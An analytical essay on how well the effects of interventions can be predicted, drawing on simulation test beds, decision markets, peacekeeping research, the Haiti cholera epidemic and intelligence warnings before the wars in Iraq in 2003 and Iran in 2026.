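Causal theories are hard to test on real countries because nobody knows the true causes of what happens there. DARPA, the American military's research agency, tried to get round this with a programme called Ground Truth. Four teams built simulated societies, so they knew every cause, and other teams studied the simulations without seeing how they worked. The simulations covered city life, financial governance, disaster response and geopolitical conflict. *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022) reports the results.

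Two research teams, led by the University of Chicago and Johns Hopkins University, took part in all three rounds. They could ask questions, request data and run experiments on the simulated people. In each round they had to explain each society by mapping which variables affected which, then predict what would happen in it, then prescribe actions to reach a given goal.

The teams explained the simulated societies poorly, never finding more than 27 percent of the true causal links in any of them. The Johns Hopkins team reached 27 percent in the conflict simulation, but only 14 percent of the links it drew there were real. The Chicago team found none of the true links in that simulation in the first two rounds. A third team received all the simulations' first-round data and still found no more than 26 percent of the links in any of them. Real societies are presumably harder to explain, since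 they are more complicated and researchers can run far fewer experiments on them.

The results of the other tests are more surprising. Between 4 and 75 percent of predictions fell within an acceptable range, compared with 25 to 100 percent of prescriptions, depending on the team, society and round. These figures exclude the conflict simulation, the test most relevant to intervention, because a problem with its results made the answers impossible to score.

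At face value, the scores suggest that choosing an action is easier than predicting an event. In 16 of the 18 cases where the same team took both tests in the same society and round, it scored higher on prescriptions than on predictions. In the second round, only 4 percent of the Johns Hopkins team's predictions about city life were acceptable, compared with all of its prescriptions.

But the two ranges aren't comparable, because the tests had different questions and different standards for an acceptable answer, so a lower score may reflect a harder test. A prediction might have to come close to a particular number, while a prescription might succeed by moving an outcome in the desired direction, which a blind guess could do about half the time. Naugle and colleagues warn against comparing even prediction scores across societies, because the tests varied so much.

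Ground Truth therefore can't settle whether prescribing is harder than predicting, but it counts against the stronger claim that people must be able to predict an outcome accurately before they can improve it. This fits the example of the gloomy adviser, who correctly judged the difference between two futures despite forecasting both wrongly.

The programme also casts some doubt on how much researchers gain from understanding causes. Teams that drew better maps did not clearly make better predictions or prescriptions, and neither did teams that collected more data. But the teams said they had mostly ignored their maps when making them, and they may have understood too little for the maps to help. With so few teams and societies, the programme could easily have missed a real benefit.

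### Simulating the future that did not happen

In *The simulation manifesto* (2021), Ian Lustick, a political scientist who builds computer models of countries, and Philip Tetlock argue that forecasters should use simulation for real decisions. They criticise the reliance on large datasets and crowds of forecasters, which work best when there are many similar cases to learn from. They want researchers to build theories of politics into working models and run them many times. An analyst could then run a model with and without an intervention and compare the simulated outcomes.

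The usual criticism of war simulations is that they only show the consequences of their own rules. Suppose an analyst runs a simulated war 1,000 times with foreign troops and 1,000 times without. The war is still going after two years in 420 of the runs with troops and 510 of the runs without, so the troops seem to lower the chance of a long war by 9 points, give or take about 4. With 100,000 runs of each kind, the margin would shrink to less than half a point. But if the model assumes that one in ten soldiers from a defeated army joins the rebels, and the true figure is four in ten, the extra runs would not correct the resulting error.

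An analyst can check whether a model reproduces past wars, but both of King and Zeng's models passed that check. Two simulations could likewise match the same history and disagree about what an intervention would do. Lustick and Tetlock's best reply is that rejecting simulation doesn't avoid assumptions, since an adviser's intuition also contains assumptions about who will fight and why. A program at least makes them visible. If changing the share of soldiers who join the rebels reverses the result, the government knows it should estimate that share more carefully before it decides. Simulation seems more useful for finding which assumptions change the result than for producing a probability that a government should trust.

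Simulated worlds can also test human forecasters. IARPA, the American agency that ran the earlier forecasting tournament, later started a programme called FOCUS (Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings). It used the strategy game *Civilization V*, in which computer-controlled civilisations trade, form alliances and fight. Forecasters studied the history of a game and estimated what would have happened if something in it had been different. The organisers could rerun the game with that change and score the estimates.

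This gives forecasters feedback they can't get from real wars, and it could show whether some ways of thinking about counterfactuals work better than others. But the skill may not carry over. A player who has learned when the game's rulers declare war has learned about the game's code, which may not help with predicting the government in Tehran. The game's rules also stay the same from one run to the next, while real leaders change their behaviour when they learn how others expect them to act. Testing whether the best forecasters in the game are also the best at forecasting the effects of real interventions would require scoring forecasts of those effects, which is the original problem.

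### Conditional questions and decision markets

Linked questions, like the pair on Metaculus about an Israeli attack on Iran, can mislead even when both forecasts are perfect. Suppose a crisis has a 30 percent chance of being severe. A foreign government sends weapons in 80 percent of severe crises and 10 percent of mild ones. War follows 50 percent of severe crises and 10 percent of mild ones, whether or not the government sends weapons.

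Before anyone knows how severe the crisis is, a forecaster should put the chance of war at 41 percent if the government sends weapons and 13 percent if it doesn't. The 28-point gap exists only because the government is more likely to send weapons when the crisis is severe, and a severe crisis is more likely to lead to war. A minister who mistook this gap for the effect of sending weapons would withhold them to prevent a war, but doing so wouldn't make war any less likely.

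Some economists hope that markets can do better, because traders lose money when they are wrong. In a decision market, people trade contracts on an outcome under each possible action, and the organisers refund the trades on any action the government doesn't take. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that governments choose policies by comparing the prices of these contracts. With Hanson's help, DARPA planned a market on political events in the Middle East, but cancelled it in July 2003 after senators objected to betting on terrorism.

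In a decision market, traders bet on what will happen if a government intervenes, but the prices can reflect the reasons for intervening as well as the effects. If traders think the government will intervene only when its spies report something alarming, they will bet that war is likely if it intervenes, even if intervention does no harm. The problem is smaller if the government bases its decision on the prices and has no information that the traders lack. But governments considering war nearly always have secret information.

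The Iraq war illustrates the difficulty. In 2002 and early 2003, traders could buy a contract that paid out if Saddam Hussein lost power by a certain date. The economists Andrew Leigh, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz used the contract's price to track the chance of war. When that chance rose by 10 points, the price of oil tended to rise by about a dollar a barrel. They inferred that a war would raise oil prices by about $10 a barrel and lower the value of American shares by about 15 percent. But in March 2003, as war became certain, oil prices fell sharply and shares rose.

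Perhaps the winter news that made war seem more likely also made it seem longer and more dangerous, and traders changed their minds in March. The estimate may even have been right, since nobody saw how oil and share prices would have moved that month without a war. Even with plenty of money at stake, traders could not separate the effect of the war from the effect of the news that came with it.

In theory, the government could solve this by announcing that it will make one decision in twenty by lottery and that only bets on those decisions will count, with the payoffs raised to make up for the long odds. A lottery is no more likely to pick intervention in a severe crisis than in a mild one. In the weapons example, the price of a bet on war would be 22 percent with or without the weapons, and the minister would correctly conclude that they make no difference.

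No government will decide at random whether to go to war, and doing so would be hard to defend, but some smaller choices within an intervention could be random. A peacekeeping mission that can't patrol every district at once could draw lots for where to start, and a donor could choose the first towns to receive aid the same way. Forecasters could then make scored predictions about the difference in outcomes between the places chosen first and the rest. The results would not show whether the mission should have been sent. They would apply only to patrols and aid in that country, and might not hold even there if militias moved from the patrolled districts to the others.

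When deciding whether to send troops, a government can at least ask its advisers why they expect the effect they do. One adviser may think troops will shorten the war by cutting the rebels' supply road. Another may think troops will lengthen it because a rival state will start arming the rebels. If the troops go, the government can see within months whether the road is closed and whether the rival's weapons have arrived, and it can score the advisers' forecasts of these events as it would any others. The scores would be indirect evidence about the troops' effect, since the rival might have sent weapons anyway. But they would give the government some reason to prefer one adviser to the other, which the length of the war alone would not.

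## Peacekeeping: an intervention with measurable average effects

Peacekeeping is the best evidence that the effects of some interventions can be predicted. The United Nations and other organisations have sent dozens of missions to countries coming out of civil wars, so researchers have many fairly similar cases to compare. Most studies find that peacekeepers make renewed fighting less likely, although some missions have failed badly and one started an epidemic.

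### What peacekeepers do

*Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (Fortna, 2004) describes four types of mission. Observer missions are small and usually unarmed, and report on whether both sides are keeping a ceasefire. Traditional peacekeepers stand between the two sides, and multidimensional missions also help with tasks such as elections. Enforcement missions are larger and better armed and, unlike the other three, can go in without the warring parties' consent.

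A few thousand lightly armed soldiers could not defeat most armies, so peacekeepers must work mainly by changing what the two sides choose. In *Warts and All, Peacekeeping Works* (Legatis, 2011), Fortna explained that peacekeepers make war less attractive and peace more rewarding, and ease each side's fears about the other's intentions. They can also settle small incidents before they grow, and make it harder for a government to shut its former enemies out of politics.

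Suppose a commander values lasting peace at 60, attacking first at 40, and suffering a surprise attack at 10. If the other side will keep the ceasefire with probability *q*, then keeping it is worth 60*q* + 10(1 − *q*) to the commander, who will attack unless *q* is above 0.60. Peacekeepers who watch the other side's barracks can warn of an attack, which might raise the value of suffering one from 10 to 30. The commander then keeps the ceasefire if *q* is above 0.33. If attacking first would also mean losing foreign aid, which lowers its value to 30, the commander keeps the ceasefire as long as there is any chance that the other side will too.

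The peacekeepers in this example prevent a war without firing a shot, but only because the commander prefers peace to attacking. A commander who valued attacking at 80 would attack no matter what the peacekeepers reported.

### Whether peace lasts longer

Fortna followed 115 periods of peace, in or after civil wars, until the end of 1999. War resumed in 42 percent of the cases without peacekeepers and 39 percent of those with them. Cases with UN missions fared slightly worse than those without them.

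Peacekeepers tended to go where peace was less likely to last. Peace usually lasts longer when one side has won outright, and peacekeepers went to only 11 percent of the countries where that had happened, compared with 78 percent of the countries where war had ended in an informal truce. Among wars since the Cold War that had no clear winner, fighting resumed in 8 of the 16 cases without UN peacekeepers and 8 of the 23 with them.

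Fortna then controlled for ten other factors, including how the war ended, how many people it killed and how developed the country was. After 1989, the risk of renewed war was almost 70 percent lower while peacekeepers of any kind were present, and about 50 percent lower while UN peacekeepers were present. If a country would otherwise have a 10 percent chance of returning to war each year, its chance of doing so within five years is 41 percent. That would fall to about 16 percent with peacekeepers of any kind present throughout, or about 24 percent with UN peacekeepers. These estimates exclude any effect that lasts after a mission leaves. When Fortna included lasting effects, the reduction was 84 percent.

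The size of the effect is very uncertain because the estimates for the period after 1989 come from only 51 cases. Given the standard error, the plausible range around the estimated 70 percent reduction is about 4 to 89 percent. For UN missions alone, the plausible range includes no effect.

King and Zeng had pointed out that countries with UN missions were very different from those without. *Do UN Interventions Cause Peace?* (Gilligan and Sergenti 2008) used matching to deal with this problem. It found that missions sent after a war had ended made peace last longer, while missions sent during a war had no detectable effect on when the war ended. This fits the example of the commander, since monitoring can't reassure anyone until there is a ceasefire.

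Harvard CARES's *A Matching Guide*, which uses their study as its example, explains that matching assumes only chance decides which of two cases that were alike beforehand gets a mission. This is a strong assumption about the Security Council. Leaders who agree to let in foreign soldiers may already be more serious about peace than those who refuse, and no dataset records how serious they are. This selection effect would make peacekeeping look more effective than it is.

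Some evidence counts against a simple version of this objection. Fortna found that consent-based missions were less likely after a formal peace treaty than after an informal truce, though signing a treaty is a poor measure of sincerity. The data probably also leave out many short ceasefires that collapsed unnoticed because no peacekeepers were present, which would make peacekeeping look less effective than it is. The evidence that peacekeeping helps after a civil war is good, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

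### Protecting civilians during a war

Peacekeepers might save lives even when they cannot end a war. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2013), in *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War*, compared the number of UN personnel in African conflicts each month from 1991 to 2008 with the number of civilians killed deliberately. More troops and more police were associated with fewer killings. In their model, increasing troops from zero to 8,000 reduced expected civilian killings from about 106 a month to fewer than two.

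However, more observers were associated with more killings, according to a summary by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum (USHMM). Observers can't stop an attack, and the UN may send them early, when violence is already getting worse, so this association doesn't mean that they cause attacks.

A fall from 106 to fewer than two is suspiciously large. A few terrible months can make up most of any count of civilian deaths, and Rwanda in 1994 is the extreme case. The political scientist Matthew Kocher wrote a critical re-analysis of the study in 2014, and Hultman and colleagues replied in 2015.

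*The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, a review of the field by Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020), concludes that many studies link peacekeepers to less violence, despite well-known problems with missions. Howard and Fortna had produced some of this evidence, but the review also draws on many studies by other researchers, with different data and outcomes. The general agreement among these studies is more convincing than any single estimate.

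### Simulating a world without peacekeepers

Most studies measure one benefit at a time, such as a longer peace or fewer deaths. Hegre, Hultman and Nygård (2018), in *U.N. Peacekeeping Really Can Be Effective. Here's How We Tabulated This*, argue that this understates the total benefit, because a smaller war is easier to end and less likely to spread. They fitted a statistical model to conflicts from 1960 to 2013, then used it to simulate 2001 to 2013 under different UN policies. They estimate that if the UN had stopped all peacekeeping in 2001, three or four more countries would have been in major conflict in 2013.

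They also simulated a much more ambitious policy, in which the UN sent well-funded missions with strong mandates to most armed conflicts. It would have cost about $17 billion a year, roughly twice what was actually spent. The journal version of the study, *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations* (2019), puts the total at $200 billion over 13 years and estimates that 150,000 fewer people would have died in the fighting than with no peacekeeping. That comes to about $1.3 million per death avoided, not counting deaths from hunger and disease.

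The estimate for ending peacekeeping is more believable than the one for expanding it. The six major conflicts in 2013 were in Afghanistan, Congo, Iraq, Nigeria, Syria and Pakistan, and only Congo had a large UN force. Fortna found that peacekeepers rarely go to countries with large armies, and gave Nigeria as an example of a government that had refused them. The estimate for expansion therefore assumes that missions would work in countries unlike most that have accepted them. It also assumes that the Security Council would agree to send them, though Russia would probably have blocked a mission to Syria.

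The studies also disagree about which missions work best. Hegre and colleagues mainly credit those with strong mandates, while Fortna found that missions based on consent did better than enforcement missions. This may be partly because a mission can have both consent and a strong mandate. The UN mission sent to southern Sudan in 2005, for example, had permission to use force to protect civilians and operated under a peace agreement that both sides had signed.

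### What happens when missions leave

*In Search of Lost Peace* (Zeng 2025; a different Zeng from King's co-author) looked at where in Africa the UN stationed peacekeepers between 1994 and 2020. It divided the continent into squares about 55 kilometres across and compared 436 that had peacekeepers at some point with about 2,400 that had fatal conflict but no peacekeepers. The probability of any deadly violence in a square fell by about 10 percentage points in the year peacekeepers arrived and by about 20 points ten years later.

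The results for deaths were worse. Deaths may have fallen by about 15 percent in the first year, though this could be due to chance. They were significantly higher eight to ten years after the peacekeepers arrived, by which time many had left. Zeng also found little sign that local economies had recovered, judging by the amount of light visible at night.

Violence was already becoming more likely in these places before the peacekeepers came. If that trend would have continued without them, the study understates how much they helped. But if they arrived when violence was near its peak, some of the later fall would have happened anyway.

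Violence quickly followed some recent withdrawals. The joint UN and African Union mission in Darfur, in western Sudan, ended on 31 December 2020, and just over two weeks later militia attacks in the city of El Geneina killed more than 100 people. In June 2023, Mali's military government told the UN to leave, and by August its army was fighting former rebels for control of the bases the peacekeepers were vacating.

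These examples don't prove that the departures caused the violence. Mali's rulers wanted to retake the north by force, and that ambition may have led them both to expel the mission and to restart the war. But the mission had been an obstacle to that plan, which is some evidence that it was restraining the government.

Budget cuts may provide better evidence, because donors make them largely for reasons unrelated to conditions in any one host country. International peace operations had 78,633 personnel at the end of 2025, 17 percent fewer than a year earlier and 49 percent fewer than in December 2016 (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute [SIPRI], 2026). In July 2026 the General Assembly approved a peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion, a cut of 10 percent (Navarro, 2026, *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs*). The UN force in Lebanon is due to close at the end of December 2026. The United States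 had demanded the closure despite what Defense News describes as frequent violations of the 2024 ceasefire (*Peacekeeping troop numbers fall to lowest in at least 25 years*, 2026).

SIPRI's Jair van der Lijn told DW, the German broadcaster, that the decline would likely lead to more conflicts, with worse effects on civilians. Research on peacekeeping's average effects supports this, but it is too early to measure the effect of the latest cuts. Researchers could eventually compare places that lost peacekeepers with similar places that kept them. They would have to account for how the UN chooses which bases to close, since it may close the safest ones first.

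### An average and a single mission

Even if peacekeeping works on average, a particular mission may fail. Fortna recorded UN peacekeepers in 25 cases since the Cold War, and war resumed in 9 of them, including two in Angola. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a town the UN had promised to protect. They had taken Dutch peacekeepers hostage, and they killed more than 8,000 Bosniaks (*The Efficacy of UN Peacekeeping in Reducing Violence against Civilians*).

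An average also doesn't show which missions succeeded. Suppose 100 countries each have a 41 percent chance of returning to war within five years, and UN missions lower it to 24 percent. About 76 of the countries will then stay at peace, but 59 of them would have done so without a mission. The missions kept the other 17 at peace, but nobody can tell which countries those are.

The same average could even include missions that did harm. If the missions had prevented 22 wars but caused 5 others, 24 countries would still have returned to war, just as if the missions had prevented 17 wars and caused none. A study of averages could not distinguish between these cases.

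Claims about a single mission are therefore much weaker than claims about the average. Hegre and colleagues cite Sierra Leone, where UN peacekeepers arrived in 1999 and the war ended about three years later. But in May 2000 rebels took hundreds of those peacekeepers captive, and Britain sent its own troops, who probably helped turn the war around. In *UN Peacekeeping and Violence in Civil Wars*, Hultman, Kathman and Shannon suggest that killings of civilians in South Sudan might have been even worse without the UN. This is plausible, since many people took shelter at UN bases there, but we can't confirm it from the killings that occurred.

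### Cholera in Haiti

Haiti had no recorded cholera outbreak in the century before 2010. That October, soldiers from Nepal joined the UN mission at a camp near the town of Mirebalais, soon after an outbreak in their own country. The UN did not test soldiers who had no symptoms. Sewage from the camp got into a stream that feeds the Artibonite, Haiti's longest river, and many people downstream drank the water. The first known cases appeared near the camp in mid-October, and within days the disease had reached the river's delta. By 2019 it had infected about 820,000 people and killed nearly 10,000, according to official counts, which probably missed many deaths at home.

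Genetic evidence made it very unlikely that the bacteria had already been living in Haiti's coastal waters and had multiplied in unusual weather, as some scientists first suspected. In 2011 Rene Hendriksen and colleagues compared the genomes of 24 samples from Nepal with samples from Haiti. The closest matches differed at only one or two of about four million positions. This shows that the bacteria had a recent common source, but not how they reached Haiti. The French epidemiologist Renaud Piarroux had separately traced the first cases to the area around the camp. Together, these findings are very strong evidence that peacekeepers brought the disease.

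The UN took six years to acknowledge its part in the outbreak. In 2011 a UN-appointed panel of experts reported that human waste had contaminated the river with a South Asian strain, but blamed a "confluence of circumstances" rather than any person or group. In 2013 the panel's members wrote that the peacekeepers were the most likely source. That year the UN rejected claims for compensation, and American courts later upheld its legal immunity. In December 2016 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised to Haitians for not doing enough about the outbreak and proposed a $400 million response. Donors provided only a small part of the money.

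The officials who sent the soldiers did not intend the epidemic and do not seem to have foreseen it, but they could have. Anyone who followed the news from Nepal could have known about the cholera there, and the camp's poor sanitation was visible. The chance that any one group of soldiers would start an epidemic was small, but preventive antibiotics and proper sewage disposal would have cost little compared with the harm an epidemic could do.

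The average effects described above exclude these deaths, because the studies count only wars and killings. The ambitious policy that Hegre and colleagues simulated would have saved about 11,500 lives a year, so the epidemic killed about as many people as that policy would have saved in ten months. Peacekeeping probably still prevents far more deaths than it causes, but a mission's effect on violence is only part of its effect on the country.

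### Why peacekeeping is easier to predict

Consent removes some of the reactions that make other interventions hard to forecast. When both sides have agreed to a mission, neither has much reason to attack it or to look for a foreign sponsor to counter it. Howard (2022), in *UN peacekeeping in Africa is working better than you might think*, contrasts peacekeeping with counterinsurgency, in which foreign troops take the government's side and often go on the offensive. Consent may also partly explain why peacekeeping succeeds, since requiring it keeps missions out of many of the wars where they would fail.

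Peacekeepers also usually try to change less. A mission that monitors a ceasefire does not have to remove a government or choose a new one, so it creates no defeated army whose soldiers might join a rebellion. But it may leave the original dispute unresolved. Jett, in *Why Peacekeeping Does Not Promote Peace*, complains that half of the UN's 12 missions at the time had lasted a total of three centuries with no solution in sight. This is a fair criticism of peacekeeping as a way to settle disputes, but a mission can be useful for decades without producing a settlement. UN soldiers have been in Cyprus since 1964, and the island has had no major fighting since 1974.

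The UN has also sent similar missions to many countries, so researchers can estimate their average effect and the UN can learn from its mistakes. Gains in some countries can make up for failures in others, though this doesn't help the countries where missions fail.

Past results are a poorer guide when a mission starts to fight. In 2013 the Security Council told a new brigade in eastern Congo to attack armed groups, above all the M23 rebels. Zeng compared map squares with and without UN bases and estimated that the change reduced deaths by about 22 percent, mainly in clashes between armed forces. It had no clear effect on violence against civilians. The estimate covers only one year and isn't statistically significant at the 5 percent level. M23 was defeated by the end of 2013, but it took up arms again in late 2021 with Rwandan support. In January 2025 it captured Goma, the region's largest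 city, while UN peacekeepers were still there.

The force that the Security Council authorised for Haiti in September 2025 is even less like the missions in these studies. Its job is to fight the gangs that control most of the capital. Haiti's government wanted the force, but the gangs have not agreed to it and there is no ceasefire to monitor. The average effect of peacekeeping after civil wars is therefore little help in predicting whether the force will succeed.

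## Warnings before the wars in Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2026

When past cases are a poor guide to a planned intervention, a government depends on what its own specialists expect. American and British specialists gave their leaders detailed warnings before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. American specialists had also studied a possible war with Iran for decades before the United States attacked it in 2026. In both cases, the specialists foresaw many of the results that later surprised the public, but they missed some important ones and warned of others that did not happen.

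### What American analysts expected in Iraq

In January 2003, two months before the invasion, the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, finished two secret papers on Iraq after Saddam Hussein. *Principal Challenges in Post-Saddam Iraq* (2003) covers the first three to five years inside the country, and the other paper covers the effects on the region. The Senate Intelligence Committee published edited versions of both in May 2007, so anyone can compare them with what happened.

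| What the first paper expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Building a democracy would be long, difficult and probably turbulent. | Iraq has held regular elections since 2005, but parties with their own militias still have great influence. |
| There was a significant chance of violence between Iraqi groups unless an occupying force prevented it. | Sunni and Shia groups fought a civil war in 2006 and 2007, while well over 100,000 American troops were in the country. |
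| Members of the old regime could wage guerrilla war, alone or with terrorist groups. | An insurgency began within months. |
| Iraq would be unlikely to split apart. | It is still one country. |
| Oil output could rise to 3.1 million barrels a day within months if the war spared the oil industry. | The war mostly spared it, but looting and sabotage followed, and output took about ten years to reach that level. |
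| By a UN estimate, a war centred on Baghdad would create 1.45 million more refugees. | Few people fled in 2003. Around two million were abroad by 2007, many of them because of the civil war. |
| The new authorities would have to account for Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. | Iraq had no stockpiles. |

The analysts did best on the dangers inside Iraq. But they mentioned guerrilla war only in the last sentence of their analysis, wrote only that it "could" happen, and left it out of the summary at the front, so a busy official might have missed it. Senator Christopher Bond, the committee's senior Republican, complained that the 2007 report had picked out whatever seemed important in retrospect, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush was told twice of Iraq challenges*. His complaint was fair about the guerrilla war, but not about the violence between Iraqi groups, which the analysts included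 in their summary and discussed several times.

They also advised that the regular army, once purged of security and intelligence officers, could help keep order until Iraq had a new police force. They warned that sending many soldiers home would make jobs even scarcer in a country where up to half of workers might already be unemployed or underemployed. On 12 March 2003, President Bush approved a plan to keep much of the army. In May, Paul Bremer, the American who ran the occupation, dissolved the army. A week earlier, he had barred senior members of Saddam's Baath party from public jobs, and tens of thousands of people, including many teachers, lost their jobs as a result.

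The analysts had expected the party to collapse on its own and thought that former members might form covert networks. They did not foresee the purge, and they could hardly have foreseen that their own government would reverse its plan for the army. They said at the start of their paper that they were not predicting an occupying force's policies, so their forecast did not cover two of the decisions that contributed most to the insurgency. Predicting an intervention's effects requires predicting the intervener's later decisions, which intelligence agencies usually avoid doing for their own government.

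Iran gained a great deal from the Iraq war, as the analysts partly expected. They wrote that Iranian leaders would try to influence the new Iraq, and that some might use contacts among Shia and Kurds to stir up opposition to the Americans, according to a summary on the Senate Democrats' website, *Report Comes Out On "Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Postwar Iraq"* (2007). But they also thought political Islam was weak among Iraq's Shia majority, and listed this among the main reasons for hope. Religious Shia parties, some with long ties to Iran, won both national elections in 2005. RAND's *The Iraq Effect* concluded that the war had helped Iran's rise, though Iran faced more limits than most people acknowledged.

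The regional paper was less accurate about weapons of mass destruction, and events in the first year fitted the forecast of the war's supporters better. Supporters had argued that victory in Iraq would persuade other states to give up these weapons. The analysts thought it would instead make some states speed up their programmes, according to Common Dreams (2007). In December 2003 Libya agreed to give up its programme, although talks had begun before the invasion. American intelligence later judged that Iran had stopped designing a nuclear warhead in the autumn of 2003.

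Islamic State rose after the three-to-five-year period the analysts were considering. The group grew out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, and several of its commanders had been officers under Saddam, so it resembled the alliance between terrorists and "ex-regime elements" that the analysts had described. It captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, in June 2014. By then it had also gained a refuge in Syria's civil war and recruits among Sunnis whom Iraq's government had mistreated. Nobody could have predicted that whole sequence in 2003. American analysts came closer in 2006, when they wrote that fighters with experience in Iraq could become leaders of jihadist groups elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times published their text as *"The Iraq Jihad Is Shaping a New Generation of Terrorist Leaders"*.

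### What leaders did with the warnings

According to *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* (2016), which presents the findings of Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war, Bush had decided in December 2002 that weapons inspections would not work and that the United States would act early in 2003. Warnings in papers finished in January could hardly have changed that decision, but there were still two months to prepare for the problems they described.

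The warnings clearly reached the top of the government, though it is much less clear who read them. The list of recipients runs to 81 pages and includes Stephen Hadley, then the deputy national security adviser. The Senate Intelligence Committee's Democratic chairman went too far in claiming, in the committee's *Rockefeller Unveils Phase II Report* (2007), that the administration "didn't plan for any of them", because the plan to keep the army addressed one warning until Bremer dropped it. Senator Dianne Feinstein, another Democrat on the committee, complained in comments quoted by The Nation that the report should have included more about how policymakers used the assessments.

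Bush replied that he had received many warnings about Iraq, "some of which happened, some of which didn't happen", and that he had weighed the risks. If so, he accepted the danger knowingly, and better forecasts might not have changed his mind. Vice President Dick Cheney had certainly considered the danger before. In 1994 he defended the decision not to march on Baghdad in 1991 by saying that doing so would have led to a "quagmire". He may have changed his mind by March 2003, when he said that Iraqis would greet American troops as liberators.

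Before the invasion of Iraq, British officials explicitly identified the risks of internal strife, Iranian interference, regional instability and al-Qaeda activity. In February 2003 the Joint Intelligence Committee told ministers in *International Terrorism* (2003) that the threat from al-Qaeda would increase as soon as military action began. Yet British planners still assumed a "relatively benign security environment". Tony Blair, the British prime minister, later told the Chilcot inquiry that nobody could have known about the difficulties that followed, but Chilcot disagreed.

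The same intelligence agencies that gave good warnings about the occupation were badly wrong about Iraq's weapons. The American and British governments accepted the judgement that supported the war and made much less use of those that complicated it. They also presented the weapons claims with more certainty than the evidence justified, as Chilcot found in Britain. In the United States, the Senate Intelligence Committee's chairman concluded from its report *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated* (2008) that the administration had repeatedly presented unsubstantiated intelligence as fact. Listening to experts is therefore not enough, because a leader who simply trusted the agencies would have believed the weapons claims as well as the warnings.

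The January papers were also easier to set aside because they described how hard Iraq would be to govern after Saddam but did not compare this with another ten years of his rule. A minister who wanted the war could accept every word and still think leaving Saddam in power was worse. The Chilcot inquiry considered that alternative and concluded that Saddam posed no imminent threat in March 2003 and that containment could have continued for some time. It estimated that the invasion and the instability after it had killed at least 150,000 Iraqis by July 2009.

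### What specialists expected in Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and on the first day Israel killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989. President Trump told Iranians to "take over your government" afterwards, and Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said the attack would create the conditions for them to do so. The two leaders also wanted to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons, which was probably their most important aim, according to Galen Jackson's *An Unlearned Lesson* (2026).

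Early in the war in Iran, the press reported two intelligence judgements made before the attack. CIA analysts had thought that if Khamenei died, hardliners from the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the Islamic Republic, might replace him. The National Intelligence Council had judged that even a large attack was unlikely to bring down the government. These reports are weaker evidence than the published papers on Iraq, because they depend on unnamed officials who may have wanted to show that their agencies had been right.

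Ewers and Tabatabai (2026), in *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy*, explain that the Islamic Republic has many military, clerical and civilian institutions whose purpose is to keep it in power. American experts had therefore long expected it to survive the deaths of senior leaders, and thought an attempt to overthrow it might strengthen the Revolutionary Guards. It has survived so far, and the attempt seems to have strengthened the Guards.

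American planning for a war with Iran had always included the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. In 2020 Ewers and Tabatabai had warned that Iran was reducing its own dependence on the strait to withstand a closure. Most experts still thought Iran would close it only as a last resort, because that would block Iran's own oil and anger China. Instead Iran closed it selectively, letting its own cargoes through, charging some foreign ships a toll in Chinese currency, and blocking its enemies' ships. The oil price rose above $100 a barrel.

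Specialists made two other large errors. They expected armed groups allied with Iran, above all Hezbollah in Lebanon, to attack Israel and American troops on a large scale. But Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah since 2023, the Houthis in Yemen waited a month before firing, and Iraqi militias did less than expected. Specialists also thought Iran would spare Gulf states that stayed out of the war, particularly Oman. But Iran fired at all six Gulf monarchies on the first day, and hit civilian targets as well as American bases.

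A president who believed every expert would therefore have worried too much about Hezbollah and too little about the Gulf. But he would not have expected the government in Tehran to fall quickly, and he would have had a plan for the Strait of Hormuz.

The public forecast of an American strike on Iran mentioned earlier, which at one point stood at 75 percent, has a Brier score of about 0.06. That is very good for a single question, but readers could not learn from the forecast what an attack would achieve.

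### Iran in December 2026

Trump first predicted that the war would last four weeks. In *Six consequences after six months of war in Iran*, Lewis, Hunnicutt and colleagues (2026) reported for Reuters that it had become a deeply unpopular stalemate by the end of August. Pakistan mediated a ceasefire, and a memorandum in June stopped the large-scale fighting, but the two sides then accused each other of violations and exchanged more strikes. Khamenei's son Mojtaba had become supreme leader. According to The Straits Times' *After six months, the Iran war has reached its endgame* (2026), inflation and hardship might lead to unrest, but the government was using repression to stay in control.

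Since then the main struggle has been over shipping. The United States has blockaded Iran, and Iran has restricted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. In September, negotiators in New York discussed lifting both measures in phases, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026). Indirect talks continued in early November, when Washington spoke of progress (AFP's *US signals 'progress' in talks with Iran to avert renewed war* (2026)). On 1 December Global Rift, a small news site, reported that a senior Iranian official had called the blockade an act of war and threatened to break it (*Iran Calls the Blockade an Act of War. Now It's Testing It* (2026)).

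The attack had killed Khamenei and severely damaged Iran's conventional forces, but Iranians had not taken over their government. As of July, Iran had made no major concessions on its nuclear programme, according to Jackson. Lebanon again suffered some of the worst effects outside Iran. Hezbollah joined the war, and Israel's air campaign in Lebanon has killed thousands of people and displaced a million.

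Experts disagree about whether the war has left the United States and its allies better off. In *The Iran War at Six Months* (Cook, Hoffman and Ewers, 2026), Steven Cook calls the result a strategic defeat for Washington unless it can reverse its losses. He argues that ships can no longer pass freely, the Gulf states are exposed to attack, and Iran has more reason than ever to build a bomb. Ed Husain, in the same collection, thinks the Arabian Peninsula is safer than before because Iran is now much weaker.

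Much of this disagreement is about what would have happened without the war. Cook mostly compares the Gulf with how it was in February 2026, when ships could pass, while Husain compares it with a future in which a nuclear-armed Iran controls the strait. Husain's comparison would be right if that future had been likely, but he gives little evidence that it was.

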